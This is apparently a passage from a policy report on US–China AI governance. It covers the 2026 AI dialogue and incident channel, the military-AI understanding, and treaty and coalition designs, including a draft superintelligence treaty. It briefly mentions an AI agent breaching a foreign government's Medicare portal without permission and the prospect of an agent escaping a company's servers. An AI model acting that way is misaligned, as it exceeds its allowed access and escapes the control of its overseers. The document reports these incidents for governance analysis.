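The United States and China have described their agreements differently from the start. After the Beijing summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no matching statement. The two accounts of the summit also differed more broadly. Liu observes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the Americans emphasized deals, while the Chinese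 presented a doctrine.

The September texts are much closer. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council, which published their versions a day apart.

| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
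| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text still uses "AI". The two texts probably mean the same thing, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and under that definition the American version would not cover any incident that has happened so far.

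Both texts promise only an exchange of views and a channel, and neither mentions testing, limits on development or a duty to report. The leaders also disagreed about how much further to go. Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Trump and Xi repeated these positions in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

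The next day Bessent announced a more specific result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. A person can also be "involved" in a decision without having the time or information to change it. The article quotes no joint text or Chinese official, so Beijing may understand the promise differently.

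Even so, the understanding is broader than the one reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It also concerns a use of AI that the Network and the Hiroshima code leave out.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The September announcement seems to have settled that a channel should exist but not how it would work. A week later, Bessent told Axios that he still planned to propose a notification process. In a speech on 10 November, he said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. He gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert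 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). AsiaOne's report on the meeting mentions no launch, so the channel probably isn't working yet.

The governments also have to agree on who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. Older agreements offer two models. Under a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, the country where an accident happens judges whether radiation could matter to a neighbour and, if so, must notify that neighbour. The World Health Organization (WHO) leaves less to a country's discretion. Under its rules, a country must report an outbreak within 24 hours if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade.

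When OpenAI breached the Medicare portal, Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor, so an American official free to judge the breach's seriousness might not have reported it. A rule covering any agent that enters a foreign government's system without permission would have required an alert. But clear rules don't guarantee prompt reports. The WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a local website, and had to ask China for details.

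A government also can't pass on information it doesn't have. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to identify the Medicare breach. California requires the largest developers to report critical incidents to the state, but a channel run by the Treasury would need that information to reach Washington quickly. Since November 2025, China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, but not every AI failure is a cybersecurity incident.

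A duty for developers to report incidents involving their own models would work less well when a criminal uses an open-weight model than when an agent escapes from a company's servers. When an attacker used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks, DeepSeek may not have known, because anyone can run a downloaded copy.

Each government also needs officials who can respond. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both, meaning that the people who understand frontier models are not the people who can give orders. In the US, Bessent has Trump's confidence but only a small staff for AI. CAISI can test models but has no power over their release, and in April the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because of past work for Anthropic. In China, the internet regulator decides which chatbots may launch, but the foreign ministry, which represents China abroad, has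 no technical staff and no authority over the regulator.

Political disputes have disrupted military channels between the United States and China. China suspended several of them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channels have since recovered. A working group on military crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). An AI channel that officials used for routine matters might survive a political dispute better than one reserved for emergencies.

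### The case against including a rival

Critics of inclusion expect a reluctant country to weaken whatever it signs. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, required nothing specific, and the nuclear exporters who included France in 1975 had to wait until 1992 for their strictest rule. But the AI texts written without China aren't clearly stricter. The Seoul commitments, which the Chinese developer Zhipu signed, go further than the G7's code. The United States has also become a major source of reluctance, so a club that excluded China to get a stronger text would still have to persuade a president who rejects global rules altogether.

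Xi's calls for safeguards don't prove that China would accept strict rules. Beijing gives up nothing by making these calls while Trump is refusing, and China didn't sign the September call for mandatory testing either. The only way to find out whether China would accept strict rules would be to offer it a specific obligation that the United States had already accepted.

Another worry is that cooperation will expose secrets. In the 1990s, American nuclear weapons laboratories worked with Chinese ones on protecting nuclear material from theft, and they held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The programme ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Methods for guarding plutonium are much less sensitive than warhead designs, but the accusations made any contact between the laboratories hard to defend. Cooperation on AI safety faces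 the same political risk, even if the researchers share nothing dangerous.

Careful limits on what the two sides share can reduce the real risk, even if they don't reduce the political one. Singer proposes that the two sides compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave. They would not explain the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could help somebody build a weapon. Singer also wants developers to advise the US government on which disclosures would give away their intellectual property.

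Membership can also make a country appear compliant when it doesn't intend to comply. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Excluding it would not have stopped the programme, and the United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969. The treaty was weak because it had no inspections, so other members couldn't tell who was complying.

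A promise about AI is therefore safest to accept when others can check it. CAISI could check a promise about a Chinese open-weight model, but not one about how a company uses an unreleased model. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is extremely hard to check, because an outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person approved it. American commanders would be unwise to rely on it, but it gives both armed forces a reason to keep people in the process, and neither had to give up a weapon.

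The evidence supports the critics most strongly on vetoes. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, so after 30 years the treaty is not in force. Even without a binding ban, its members have built most of a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

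Majority voting can remove the veto, as when the UN appointed its scientific panel over American opposition. It works well for commissioning a report, but it would not make the United States or China open a laboratory to inspectors.

### How much each design asks a rival to reveal

Inclusion doesn't have to mean full membership. The possible designs differ most in how much a rival would have to show the others.

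| Design | What a party would reveal | What the others could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Observer in the Network | How its testers work | Whether their methods are compatible |
| Cooperation on limited topics | Methods for agreed subjects only | How to test for or prevent a specific danger |
| Scientists' dialogues | Personal views and published research | Which dangers the other country's experts take seriously |
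| Small core with published terms | Whatever the terms require | Whether a newcomer meets them |
| US–China treaty, later extended | The location and use of AI chips | Whether anyone is training a banned model |

Giving China observer status in the Network would be the smallest change. The Network's first two joint exercises used open-weight models that Chinese laboratories could already download, so a Chinese observer would have learned few secrets. The obvious candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association. It doesn't test models itself, but several of its members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist. Asia Society reports that American officials, including CAISI's, have so far not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at summits that both attended.

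Cooperation limited to safe topics would go further. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues judge research areas by whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that research on verification (ways to check what another party is doing with AI) and shared protocols (such as an agreed procedure for handling a particular risk) may be suitable. Rivals would also need verification for any stricter agreement later.

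Asia Society suggests starting with nuclear and biological misuse, because neither government wants small states or terrorists to get such weapons. The United States can offer experience in detecting nuclear misuse. Since April 2024, its nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge on a Top Secret system. The agency and Anthropic also developed a filter to detect such misuse, and other American developers are learning the method.

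Cyberattacks are more urgent but harder to discuss, because the United States accuses China of hacking its infrastructure. Trump's June executive order makes discussion even harder because it focuses American testing on cyber capabilities and classifies the benchmarks. The government's newest tests are therefore among the hardest for it to share.

Scientists can talk when their governments won't, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Western and Chinese researchers since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Chinese participants included Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. None of these scientists can commit a government to anything, but Yao later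 helped to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, which gave ideas from the meetings at least one route into a semi-official body.

### A small core that others can join

The Network never published a reason for leaving China out, so China could not have known what it had to do to join. A group could avoid this problem by publishing its terms, such as requiring each member to have an independent testing body and to report certain incidents within a fixed time. Published terms would also test a rival's sincerity, because a country that asked to join would have to either meet them or refuse in public.

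The group also has to decide when its rules take effect. A company that accepts a costly rule may want to know that its rivals have accepted it too. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption of the relevant chemicals, had ratified it. Unlike the test ban, it did not require any particular country to ratify.

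An AI agreement could use computing power in the same way. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for everyone else. The share the agreement required would determine which countries it could go ahead without.

| Share of computing power required | Could start without both | Could start without the United States | Could start without China |
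|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 11–25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 26–85% | No | No | Yes |
| Over 85% | No | No | Yes for neither, since it needs both |

A two-thirds rule like the Montreal Protocol's would therefore give a veto to the United States but not to China. Beijing would probably object, and American developers would have little protection against a Chinese rival that stayed outside. A threshold above 85 per cent would protect both countries' developers, but it would also give each country a veto. The shares will also change, and they measure computers rather than what developers achieve with them.

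### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The most demanding proposal is the full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council. Other countries with significant power over AI could join the council later, and as many countries as possible would join the treaty.

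The draft sets its limits by the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The draft's upper limit on training calculations is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model needs its strictest safety duties. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many calculations as the draft would allow. Companies could keep running their existing models. Researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of calculations, so new models trained just under the limit would be more capable each year. The draft therefore also bans some research into better methods.

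To verify compliance, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and require owners to keep any group larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and small companies. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant devices on them might later replace some inspections.

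Scher and colleagues also estimate how much time wider membership would add. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. On these figures, including China would make the delay roughly four times as long, but other countries would still need to join. The council would therefore press holdouts with sanctions and export controls, and disrupt their projects if necessary.

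A council of two prevents a third country from vetoing decisions, but each founder could still block the other. The draft also requires the transparency that Coe and Vaynman identify as the main obstacle to arms control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They consider these drawbacks less serious than the risk of extinction, so anyone who thinks extinction is much less likely than they do has less reason to accept the drawbacks.

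They also acknowledge that no government has the political will for the treaty today, and propose reaching it in stages. The September agreement could be an early stage, but a channel for warnings is a very long way from foreign inspectors in data centres.

### Coalitions without Washington or Beijing

Countries that can't persuade either power could still act together. The best-known precedent is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which Canada and other mid-sized countries negotiated after talks that included the major military powers had produced only weak limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and they destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. Russia's absence eventually mattered to its neighbours, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty because of the Russian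 threat.

The landmine treaty worked mainly because its members owned and used mines themselves. A similar AI coalition without the United States and China would have almost no frontier models to give up, so it would have to influence developers abroad.

A club has some power over companies that want to sell in its markets, as the EU does through its AI Act. If a larger coalition adopted the same rules, it would be more expensive for a company to leave those markets instead of complying, though this would do little about systems that a company never sells.

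Testing is more promising because a coalition can do some of it without permission, at least on open-weight models. Testers outside the United States also protect against political interference. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations, according to Asia Society. CAISI was publishing again by late July, but a coalition with its own testers could have kept publishing during the pause.

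A smaller country could also test models for both rivals. The US government would not let Chinese inspectors examine an unreleased OpenAI model, but it might accept a test that both sides had agreed on, run by engineers in Singapore, which already works with researchers from both countries. The testers would report only whether the model passed. Both governments would have to trust the testers to be honest and to keep the model from being stolen. No country has yet offered to do this for frontier models.

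In theory, the chip supply chain offers the strongest leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory they need. If the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments stopped exports together, both powers would struggle to expand their computing capacity, though they could keep using the chips they had.

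These governments seem unlikely to use their supply chains against the United States. South Korea and Taiwan rely on it for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts that Washington could withhold. In the DigiChina forum, the researcher Feifei Hung warns that even appearing to hedge against Washington could cause trouble for Taiwan. The Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023, but only after pressure from the United States. A coalition could use its supply chains against one power with the other's support, but probably not against both.
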